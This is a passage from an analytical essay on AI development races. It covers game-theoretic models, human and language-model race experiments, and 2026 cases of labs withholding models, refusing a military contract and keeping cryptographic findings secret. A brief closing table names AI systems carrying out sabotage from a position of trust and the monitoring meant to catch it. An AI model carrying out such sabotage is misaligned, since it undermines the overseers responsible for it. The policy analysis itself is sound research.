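- Above about 20%, the leader can wait as well, and if the other state catches up, both deploy the weaker version.

A safety advance that lowers this chance from 21% to 16% therefore makes a disaster more likely overall, because both states respond by deploying everything they have. A further advance that lowers it to 6% makes a disaster less likely, because they have nothing more to deploy. These figures describe the safest equilibrium in each range, so real rivals might limit deployment less.

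Stafford and colleagues also find that incremental safety advances are more likely to backfire between rivals with low enmity. Bitter enemies may already be deploying their riskiest technology, so they have less caution to give up. In their draft, they suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the results would substantially reduce the danger, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it over the more powerful one.

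Their model also gives reason to doubt that a lab must protect its lead to keep the race safe. When enmity is high and the state that is behind has reasonably effective technology, that state takes the risk of deploying early, and it becomes more careful if it catches up. Armstrong and colleagues' model implies the reverse under full information, because a smaller lead leaves the winner less room for safety. The results differ partly because Stafford's states can wait until they understand the technology better, while Armstrong's teams choose once.

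### Larger budgets and help for the careful lab

A lab may announce that it has doubled its safety budget when it has doubled every other budget too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, offer a way to work out whether that makes its AI safer. In their model, a lab buys compute and divides it between performance, Xₚ, and safety, Xₛ. These produce

p = B·Xₚ^β and s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

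Here p is the performance of the lab's AI, and s is the odds that the lab does not cause a disaster (odds of 9 mean a 90% chance). A and B measure how productive the lab is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how strongly results grow with compute. The exponent θ represents the safety tax, which is the extra effort needed to make a more powerful system safe.

Multiplying both kinds of spending by a factor c multiplies the odds of safety by c^(α − θβ). Increasing both budgets by the same factor therefore raises the odds only if θ is below α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a lab quadruples both budgets. If θ is 0.5, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 41%. If θ is 1.5, they fall by 29%, even though the lab spends four times as much on safety. For two identical labs, Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive compute makes the race safer only if θ is above α/β, and cheaper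 compute makes it safer only if θ is below α/β.

In their main version, any lab can cause a disaster, whether it wins or loses. So a lab's safety work has value even if the lab falls behind, because it removes one source of danger. Armstrong and colleagues' model excludes this benefit by assumption.

A funder who wants a safer industry might subsidize its most careful lab. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single lab makes the race almost safe, because the lab's rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy may make the race more dangerous. When only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the more cautious lab is better than helping its rival if it considers safety much harder to achieve than the rival does. If it is only somewhat more cautious, helping it often makes the race more dangerous.

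A different meaning of "careful" can reverse the advice. If the careful lab expects to lose more from a disaster, subsidizing its rival is often safer. The subsidy relieves competitive pressure on the reckless lab, and the careful lab does not cut its own safety much in response. Jensen and colleagues checked these results numerically at many settings but did not prove them in general, so the results are better evidence that the intuition can fail than of how often it does.

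### More safety research at every lab

Gan quantifies what would happen in the three-lab race if a rule raised safety research from 5% to 25% of each lab's compute.

If every lab raises safety's share of compute from 5% to 25%, safety knowledge accumulates only about 1.6 times as fast, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the rest grows with the square root of the share. Labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves no compute for customers. The risk falls by 21 percentage points, from 75% to 53.6%. A common rule on the pace of research would lower it by 69 points with safety still at 5%, and would bring it to 4.1% with safety at 25%.

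Gan also considers safety research that becomes more productive, so that each month of it yields more knowledge.

| Knowledge gained per month | Share of compute in capability research | Risk if research had stayed at 50% | Risk in the race | Reduction lost to faster racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 61% | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 78% | 51% | 59% | 34% |
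| Twice | 95% | 32% | 44% | 29% |

Faster racing offsets only 26% to 34% of the gain, probably because these labs are already close to their maximum speed. Moving from 50% to 95% research shortens the takeoff period only from 18 months to 14.6. When safety research becomes twice as productive, labs reach the 95% ceiling and the share offset starts to fall, much as the limit on capability weakens the offset in Trammell's model.

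In this setting, more safety work at every lab makes the industry safer, but by less than it would if labs kept their old pace. We can learn little from this result about what an individual lab gives up by doing more safety work. Gan fixes the safety share himself and gives customer service no value in the labs' payoffs, so a lab free to choose would move the compute that serves its customers into safety. He also doesn't calculate what happens when only one lab raises its share.

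### Safety methods that spread

A lab's safety work can also make other labs' models safer. In the earlier example, six labs each have an independent 2% chance per year of causing a severe harm, which makes industry risk 11.4%. If one lab finds a method that halves its own risk and keeps it secret, industry risk falls by 0.9 of a percentage point. If it publishes the method and all six labs adopt it, industry risk falls by 5.6 points, to about 5.9%. Even if faster racing cancelled a third of that reduction, the rest would still be about four times what the lab achieves by itself. In this case, generalizing from one lab to the industry underestimates the benefit.

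Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, is probably the best-known method to have spread this way. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described a version of it in 2017. In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic, by then competitors, each published work on training language models with it. Trammell cites it as a possible example of risk compensation, because more reliable models may make labs comfortable releasing more capable ones. Its spread is good evidence that rivals adopt one another's methods, but it does not show how much total risk fell.

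Publishing a method can be worse than keeping it secret if labs compensate fully. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team example, a free method that adds 0.1 to both teams' probability of success leaves the risk at 50%. If only one team has the method, the risk falls to about 48%, because that team can use part of its advantage to stay safer. An unnoticed flaw in a method that every lab uses can also cause correlated failures.

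When sharing safety research does help other labs, the lab that pays for it gets only part of the benefit, so it has too little reason to fund it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research is probably in short supply for this reason, since algorithms spread easily and the costs come up front. It recommends public grants, and suggests that compulsory insurance through a mutual owned by the AI companies would in effect make them fund safety research together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also proposes joint safety research, to avoid a race to the bottom.

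*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a similar problem between a company that provides a model and the businesses that build products on it. The provider's safety work benefits all these businesses, but it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates with them, so it may invest too little. The businesses tend to invest more than would maximize their joint profits, because an AI system that makes fewer costly mistakes lowers a firm's costs and helps it take sales from competitors.

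For mistakes of this kind, safety work can therefore improve a company's market position. Some customers will also pay for it. Government and business buyers tend to be more risk-averse than consumers, according to CNAS (2026), a US think tank. But Tsoy's model covers everyday failures such as toxic output or unqualified advice, not catastrophes, which would mostly harm people who are not the company's customers. In Tsoy's model, a required minimum level of safety raises investment, though a strict one also cuts profits and may drive the provider out of the market.

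## Experiments in which people and language models race each other

Researchers have begun to test whether the safety of an AI race depends mostly on who is in it. They ask people, and more recently language models, to play the part of AI companies. The argument being tested is that if the people who run the labs are careful, the race between them will be careful too, which is an inference from the members of a group to the group as a whole.

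### Safe and unsafe development

Most of these experiments use the race from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). The race takes W steps, and teams choose in each round between safe and unsafe development. A safe team pays a cost c and advances one step. An unsafe team avoids the cost and advances s steps, where s is greater than 1. In each round the teams share a small benefit b in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize B. A team that always develops unsafely suffers a setback with probability p and loses everything it has earned. A team that is unsafe half the time faces half that probability.

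Suppose the prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. Two safe teams split it after W rounds, so each earns B/2W per round. Two unsafe teams finish s times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p, so each earns (1 − p)·sB/2W. Both teams are better off safe if

p > 1 − 1/s

A single team faces a different choice. Against a safe rival, an unsafe team takes the whole prize and earns (1 − p)·sB/W. Against an unsafe rival, a safe team wins almost nothing. If a team thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, it does better by being safe only if

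B/2W > (1 − p)·(sB/W + sB/2W), or p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where all teams would gain if all developed safely, but each has reason not to. With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a larger field is more likely to include an unsafe team, which then wins.

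Teams in this model copy whoever earns more. In the dilemma zone, careful teams lose, so others stop imitating them and unsafe development comes to dominate. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated uneven competition, where a few teams compete with many others and many teams compete with only a few, and found that unsafe development became much rarer in this zone.

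### The race with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned the AI race model into a two-player game. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and 340 completed the game. Each participant represented a company and played against a randomly matched, anonymous competitor. Both chose at the same time, then saw each other's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

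A safe choice moved a player's company one step forward and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps. In each round, both players earned 1 unit if both were safe and 2 units if both were unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. These payoffs include the 1-unit cost of being safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

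Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was proportional to the player's share of unsafe choices, with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who always chose unsafely. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing those earnings.

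The table shows expected earnings for players who make the same choice in every round. The last column gives the average share of unsafe choices that participants made from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 55.8% |
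| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56.4% |

At 60% and 90%, a player limited to these two strategies should match their rival's choice, safe or unsafe. So even someone who dislikes risk may choose unsafe development if they expect their rival to.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%. They found practically no difference (d = −0.03, where d is the gap between group averages in standard deviations). At 90%, two players who are always unsafe can expect to earn about a ninth of what two safe players earn, yet participants made unsafe choices more than half the time.

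The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members were unsafe more often than those in the 60% group (d = 0.34) and the 90% group (d = 0.32). This is weaker evidence that the level of risk matters, because the groups also differed in other ways. About 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. When the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and risk preference, and allowed for paired players influencing each other, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

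### Careful people and their rivals

Before the race, each participant chose one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. Participants who chose safer gambles made about as many unsafe choices in the race as the others, though they should have made fewer if careful people make for a careful race. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Humans Are More Diverse* and found a correlation of −0.015 between taste for risk and unsafe play. With 341 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.09, so this measure of caution predicts very little.

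A single gamble is a crude measure, though, and it shows only how people feel about risking their own money. A lab leader who worries about harming others is careful in a different sense, which the game could not measure because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it.

The rival's last move had a larger effect on whether a player would be unsafe than falling a step behind did. Fernández Domingos and Han estimate that a player who was safe in the last round, and who would have a 50% chance of being unsafe in the next if the rival had also been safe, has about a 65% chance if the rival was unsafe (a coefficient of 0.607 in log-odds). When both players had just been safe, being one step further behind raised a 50% chance of being unsafe to about 57% (a coefficient of −0.296 for each step ahead).

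The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests. It was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the researchers excluded each player's first choice. The pattern reversed after a player's own unsafe move, and players who were ahead were then somewhat more likely to be unsafe again.

The effect of the rival's last move may also partly reflect differences between pairs. If some pairs are more unsafe than others throughout, their members will seem to copy each other. In a second analysis that gave each group its own baseline, the coefficient for the rival's move fell from 0.607 to 0.282 and narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers had not planned in advance to test either effect, and they describe both as associations rather than causes.

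The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to be unsafe other than catching up. Only winners risked a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the higher payoff for unsafe development at no risk. If the maximum risk is 90% and the rival is always unsafe, a player who is safe once and then always unsafe stays half a step behind and can expect 16.6 units, compared with 6.8 for being unsafe from the start. Some unsafe choices by losing players may therefore have been prudent.

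### The race with language models

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, with copies of the same model competing against each other. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The human average was 56%.

A model can match the human average without playing as people do. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to that average, but its rival's last move barely helped to predict what it did next, whereas for people the rival's last move was by far the best predictor. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. People varied much more. When the researchers sorted all the games into eleven common patterns, human players appeared in all eleven and Claude Opus 5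 in only two.

Differences between developers also appear in other games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that four Anthropic models cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models did so between 1.5% and 6.3% of the time. Yet GPT-5-nano, another small OpenAI model, was the most careful player in the race. How cooperative a model is in one game may therefore be a weak predictor of how careful it will be in another.

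Describing a language model as careful did change its play. Pham and colleagues added one of six descriptions of the company's executive to the prompt, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Models given the most risk-taking description made unsafe choices more often than with the most cautious one, by 50 to 98 percentage points depending on the model. Among people, the average share of unsafe choices stayed between 49% and 62% whichever gamble they had chosen. The result shows that an operator can make these models play carefully, but it doesn't show that they have a stable attitude to risk, because a description in a prompt works much like an instruction.

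It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time.

### More than two companies

Pham and colleagues report results for only two models in races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. The corresponding rates for GPT-5.4-nano were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model shows the steady increase one might expect from Han and colleagues' finding that the dilemma zone widens with more teams.

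These figures are weak evidence about the effect of competition, because each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races. The payoffs also changed with the number of players. The benefit shared in each round stayed at 4 units and the cost of being safe at 1, so three safe companies each earned 0.33 units per round, while five safe companies each lost 0.2. A model that was less careful in a larger group might have been reacting to lower profits rather than to more rivals. The experiments also had no matching two-player race for comparison.

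### Private setbacks and shared catastrophes

Games like these can show how people's choices vary with a rival's conduct and their own position in a race, but not whether competition itself makes people less careful, because no participant developed the technology alone. Participants competed for £2 against strangers they could not talk to or make binding promises to. They had no reputation to protect and faced no regulators or courts. Some of these omissions probably made participants more reckless than they would be in a real race, but the small prize could have made them more careful, because it gave them little reason to cut corners.

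In the game, a setback harms only the winner, while in Gan's model a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. This difference matters most when inferring from careful people that the race will be careful. Han and colleagues tried a version in which safe teams also lose some or all of their earnings when an unsafe rival has a disaster. The thresholds for a short race stayed the same, because a team that has lost the race has little left to lose. That version is therefore little evidence about a disaster in which the losers would lose far more than their earnings from the race.

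In Polborn's model, where a catastrophe harms everyone, careful people have even less influence. In any equilibrium without randomised choices, all players adopt the same level of restraint, even if some care much more about winning than others. Whether that level is stable depends only on the player who values winning most. If each group settled on its safest stable level, five careful players and one reckless one would show the same restraint as six reckless ones.

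In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied language models in a game with a shared catastrophe but no race. Each of six players starts with 40 units and puts 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of the 120-unit target, they all lose their remaining units with a known probability. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half of their games when that probability was 90% and in none when it was 10%. Four of the five language models contributed almost the same amount at every level of risk above zero.

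Small shortfalls by individual players could make the whole group miss its target. Copies of Qwen3-235B typically contributed their fair share of 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so each gave about 18 of the 20 units needed. Groups of only Qwen players reached the target in just 2% of games. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached it, but when a Qwen player replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. However, one copy of Grok 4.20, which usually contributed far more than its share, was enough for five Qwen players to reach the target in most games.

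## Withholding a model or refusing a customer

In the game with a shared catastrophe, one generous player was sometimes enough to save the group. A common argument against restraint by a single AI lab assumes that nothing similar happens in the industry. It holds that if the lab doesn't release a model or take a contract, someone else will, so the lab loses the business and the harm happens anyway.

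This replacement argument can be true of each lab individually but false of all of them together. Suppose three labs have built equally good models that would help criminals break into computer networks, and a fourth lab needs six more months to build one. If one of the three withholds its model, criminals use one of the other two, so each lab can truthfully say that its own decision makes no difference. But if all three withhold their models, criminals have to wait six months. It would therefore be a fallacy of composition to conclude that the three decisions together make no difference.

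### Parfit on acts that make no difference

The philosopher Derek Parfit examined this kind of reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither made a difference, because the other's shot would have killed the man anyway. If only the difference each act makes counted, neither would have done any harm. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the act makes nothing worse by itself.

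He limits the set to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Someone who fired at the same man and missed is not in that group. In the labs example, the group is the three labs that have the model, and the fourth joins it after six months.

Parfit accepts replacement reasoning in some cases. In another of his examples, four people are needed to raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. A woman about to help could instead save ten other people elsewhere on her own, and a fifth person is ready to take her place at the lift. If she credits herself with a quarter of the hundred lives, she will stay, because 25 is more than ten. But if she leaves, all 110 people live. She is right to reason that someone else will do it, because the rescuers together save the most people when she acts on the difference she makes.

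He also describes a thousand torturers who together cause agony, though each increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Nobody would have replaced a torturer who refused, and each one's contribution is real but tiny. A model that adds half a percentage point to the risk from models rivals already sell resembles this case more than it resembles the shooting.

Parfit's conclusion is about whether an act is wrong, and it does not show that one lab's restraint protects anybody. If two of the three labs release their models and the third withholds its own, the third has no part in the harm, but criminals still have what they need. His account is useful in practice for identifying who would have to agree to a common rule, which must cover at least the smallest group whose restraint would prevent the harm.

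### Timing and quality of the substitute

Labs rarely finish comparable models at the same time. Suppose lab A has a dangerous model now, lab B will have a similar one in one month, C in three and D in six, and D will certainly release its model.

| Labs that withhold | Delay before criminals have such a model |
|---|---|
| A only | 1 month |
| B, C or both, but not A | None |
| A and C | 1 month |
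| A and B | 3 months |
| A, B and C | 6 months |

C's restraint gains three months if both of the other developers also withhold their models, and nothing if either releases one. C may therefore be right to call its restraint pointless before the others have decided, but wrong if both then hold back.

The effect of withholding a model also depends on how likely another lab is to release a substitute. If five other labs each have an independent 30% chance of releasing one, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. "Someone else will" can be a good prediction even when each lab individually will probably hold back.

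Finally, the substitute may be less harmful, or more. Over a period of T months, if a substitute arrives after d months and does q times as much harm per month as the withheld model would have done, the share of harm avoided is

[d + (1 − q)(T − d)] / T

If a substitute arrives after three months and does 80% as much harm per month, withholding avoids 30% of the harm over 24 months. If there is also a 17% chance that no substitute ever arrives, the expected share avoided rises to about 42%. If the substitute is certain to arrive after three months and does 20% more harm per month than the original, perhaps because its maker is less careful, withholding increases total harm by about 5%.

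These figures treat other labs' decisions as given, but those labs may be reasoning in the same way. If each lab would release its model only because it expects another to, the prediction comes true because they all believe it. None would release if they all expected restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's model has a similar range in which either racing or pacing can sustain itself.

### Claude Mythos Preview

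Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Anthropic gave selected partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The AI vendor WaveSpeed lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among them, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Partners could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems, but not for general product development.

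The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

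A substitute for Mythos Preview was available within 23 days of Anthropic's announcement. On 30 April, Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview and that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level security tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI had earlier reported 73% for Mythos Preview, so the difference between that model's two scores is larger than the gap between the two models.

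An open-weight substitute took longer to arrive and was weaker. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed the simulation in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. Moonshot later published the model's weights, according to TechInformed.

| Model | Test reported in 2026 | Access | Simulated attack completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Selected partners | 3 of 10 |
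| GPT-5.5 | April | General | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | Selected partners | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later test | May | General | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | Weights published later | 1 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models of similar ability. Even a difference as large as six successes against three would arise by chance more than a third of the time if the two models were equally good. But AISI also found that the newer version of Mythos Preview completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. So the substitute may have matched the model that Anthropic announced in April but not the one Anthropic's partners had in May. The simulations also have no active defenders, and they measure what a model can do, which may be more than a company's safeguards let ordinary customers do with it.

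Withholding Mythos Preview therefore delayed public access to a roughly comparable model by about three weeks at most, and it was perhaps three months or more before anyone could download a weaker one. Even a short delay can be valuable if defenders use it. By 2 June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. But GPT-5.5 was available for more than half of the eight weeks up to that date, and finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it.

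If the model had been released publicly in April, the same partners could have scanned the same software, but attackers could have scanned it too. The benefit of withholding it is therefore the number of flaws that defenders fixed before attackers would have found them. Nobody has observed that number. By late August, defenders' preparation was far from complete. Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

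Anthropic's decision may also have helped establish a norm. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available in April, but in September it said it would at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This sequence is equally consistent with OpenAI following Anthropic's example and with OpenAI acting on its own judgment that Astra had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. By then the law also required some restraint. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records that US export controls interrupted access to a later model, Mythos 5, until the government approved its return to a set of US organisations.

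### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A large customer that one lab turns away can look for another supplier. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense spent weeks negotiating over military use of Anthropic's models. The company wanted its contracts to exclude the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and argued that the technology was not yet capable enough to support either use safely.

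On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. He also told everyone who does business with the military to end all commercial activity with the company, and President Trump directed the federal government to stop using its technology, according to The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no legal authority for such a broad ban and that it would challenge any designation in court. The formal designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. It required defence contractors to certify that they did not use Anthropic's Claude models in their work with the Pentagon, The Next Web (2026) reported on 6 March.

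A substitute was available almost at once. In a statement of 5 March, Anthropic mentioned a deal between the Pentagon and OpenAI that OpenAI itself later called confusing. The deal was announced at about the same time as the designation. But after signing the deal, OpenAI may have needed time to take over Anthropic's work, because Anthropic had supported the military since June 2024 and had been the first frontier lab to deploy models on the government's classified networks.

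How well OpenAI could substitute for Anthropic depends mainly on the limits in its contract. If the contract kept both limits Anthropic wanted, Anthropic lost the business but the two uses remained excluded. If it kept neither, the Pentagon gained a supplier for the uses Anthropic had refused. Anthropic's statement does not give the terms of OpenAI's contract.

The argument that a careful supplier should stay to prevent something worse was weak here. A lab that stays and keeps its limits may do more good than one that leaves, but the Pentagon had rejected Anthropic's limits, so the company could have stayed only by giving them up.

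The only certain effect of Anthropic's refusal is that the company did not agree to supply its models for either purpose. Its effect on what the military does is unknown. The Pentagon might never have used Claude in those ways, and OpenAI's terms might have been looser if Anthropic had quietly accepted the Pentagon's. The effect on other labs could go either way. A public refusal may encourage them to state their own limits, but the punishment makes doing so riskier and makes it more likely that another lab will accept the Pentagon's terms.

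The Pentagon's options also limit what a joint refusal could achieve. If it needs only one supplier, restraint is a weakest-link problem, because the most willing lab determines what the Pentagon can buy. If every frontier lab insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon could accept them, but it could also try to compel a company to comply, or try to adapt an open-weight model itself. By Parfit's definition, the smallest group that could prevent these uses might therefore include the Pentagon.

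### The joint statement on cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had found the weaknesses.

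The two labs made these findings separately, which is direct evidence that "someone else will" was true of them. If one lab had published, the other's secrecy would have been useless, just as one shooter's restraint is useless when the other fires. By both withholding the findings, the labs kept them secret, which neither could have done alone, but this lasts only as long as no third party makes the same discovery.

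The companies withheld only part of their cryptography research. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that did not affect any systems in use. On 30 November the company published a theoretical attack on some of the newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Johnson's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) distinguishes that work from the secret findings, which do affect some standards in use. This resembles ordinary responsible disclosure, in which researchers delay the details of a flaw until people have had time to protect themselves.

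The joint statement did not announce a pause in the research itself, but two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency. According to the Reuters story, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) confirms that the government asked for a pause but says it is unclear whether every lab complied.

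The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser defends the secrecy but opposes the pause. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she welcomes careful disclosure but argues that slowing legitimate research does not stop adversaries, because nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of labs. The security expert Christopher Soghoian made the same point to Reuters: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on that.

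This is the replacement argument again, applied to a group of American labs instead of a single one. Even if an agreement covers all of them, it is still unilateral restraint relative to labs elsewhere. Soghoian's objection also applies more strongly to the pause than to the secrecy. A foreign lab that wants the secret findings has to rediscover them, which takes time even if it is certain to succeed. A pause doesn't slow that lab, and it keeps the paused labs from finding further weaknesses that they could warn defenders about. But if the paused labs have poor security, the pause does leave thieves with fewer results to steal, and VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

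Secrecy is useful only if people replace the vulnerable encryption before others make the same discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would finish moving their systems to quantum-resistant standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and their critical systems sooner. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up as well, and eight large technology companies backed a faster move. One of the Reuters sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. That figure describes models in general and may not apply to this kind of mathematics. If it does, a Chinese lab could repeat the discoveries by early March 2027, even counting from the day of the joint statement, and the two companies may not have finished by then.

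Partial secrecy also has drawbacks. Neither the labs nor the government named the affected standards, and Johnson describes the speculation that followed, including rumours that widely used encryption was already broken. Every capable rival also learned from the announcement that there was something to find. The labs could hardly have avoided this, because they needed to give others a reason to move quickly. Nobody yet knows whether full publication would have led to a faster migration or an earlier attack.

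For some data, the delay may not help at all. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a notice in which the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. Adopting new encryption cannot protect the copies they have already stored.

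## Anthropic's 2026 policy: what one company will do alone

Those were decisions about particular models and contracts. Anthropic also has a standing policy on the precautions it will take whatever its rivals do. In February 2026 it rewrote that policy, arguing that a pause by one careful lab could leave the world less safe.

### The 2023 policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a safety framework of this kind. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. If it could not do so in time, it would pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the 2023 policy as a public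 commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

The commitment bound only Anthropic, but the company later explained that it had expected the policy to push its own staff to build better safeguards and to encourage rivals to adopt similar policies (Anthropic, 2026). Both happened to some extent. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, in May 2025 at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version of Anthropic's policy.

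Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other labs to act. But its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. Meanwhile, the US government prioritised competitiveness and growth. Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND, a US research organisation, considers its highest security standard, SL5, currently unattainable, and thinks a company would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

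### Plans for one company and advice for all

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and the company has amended it four times since, most recently on 8 July with version 3.4. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 12 November the newest entry on the company's policy page was a risk report from August.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The table summarises both lists.

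| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 safeguards | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds | Extend those safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security close to RAND's second-highest level, SL4 |
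| Carry out sabotage from a position of trust | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour and on how it monitors them | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
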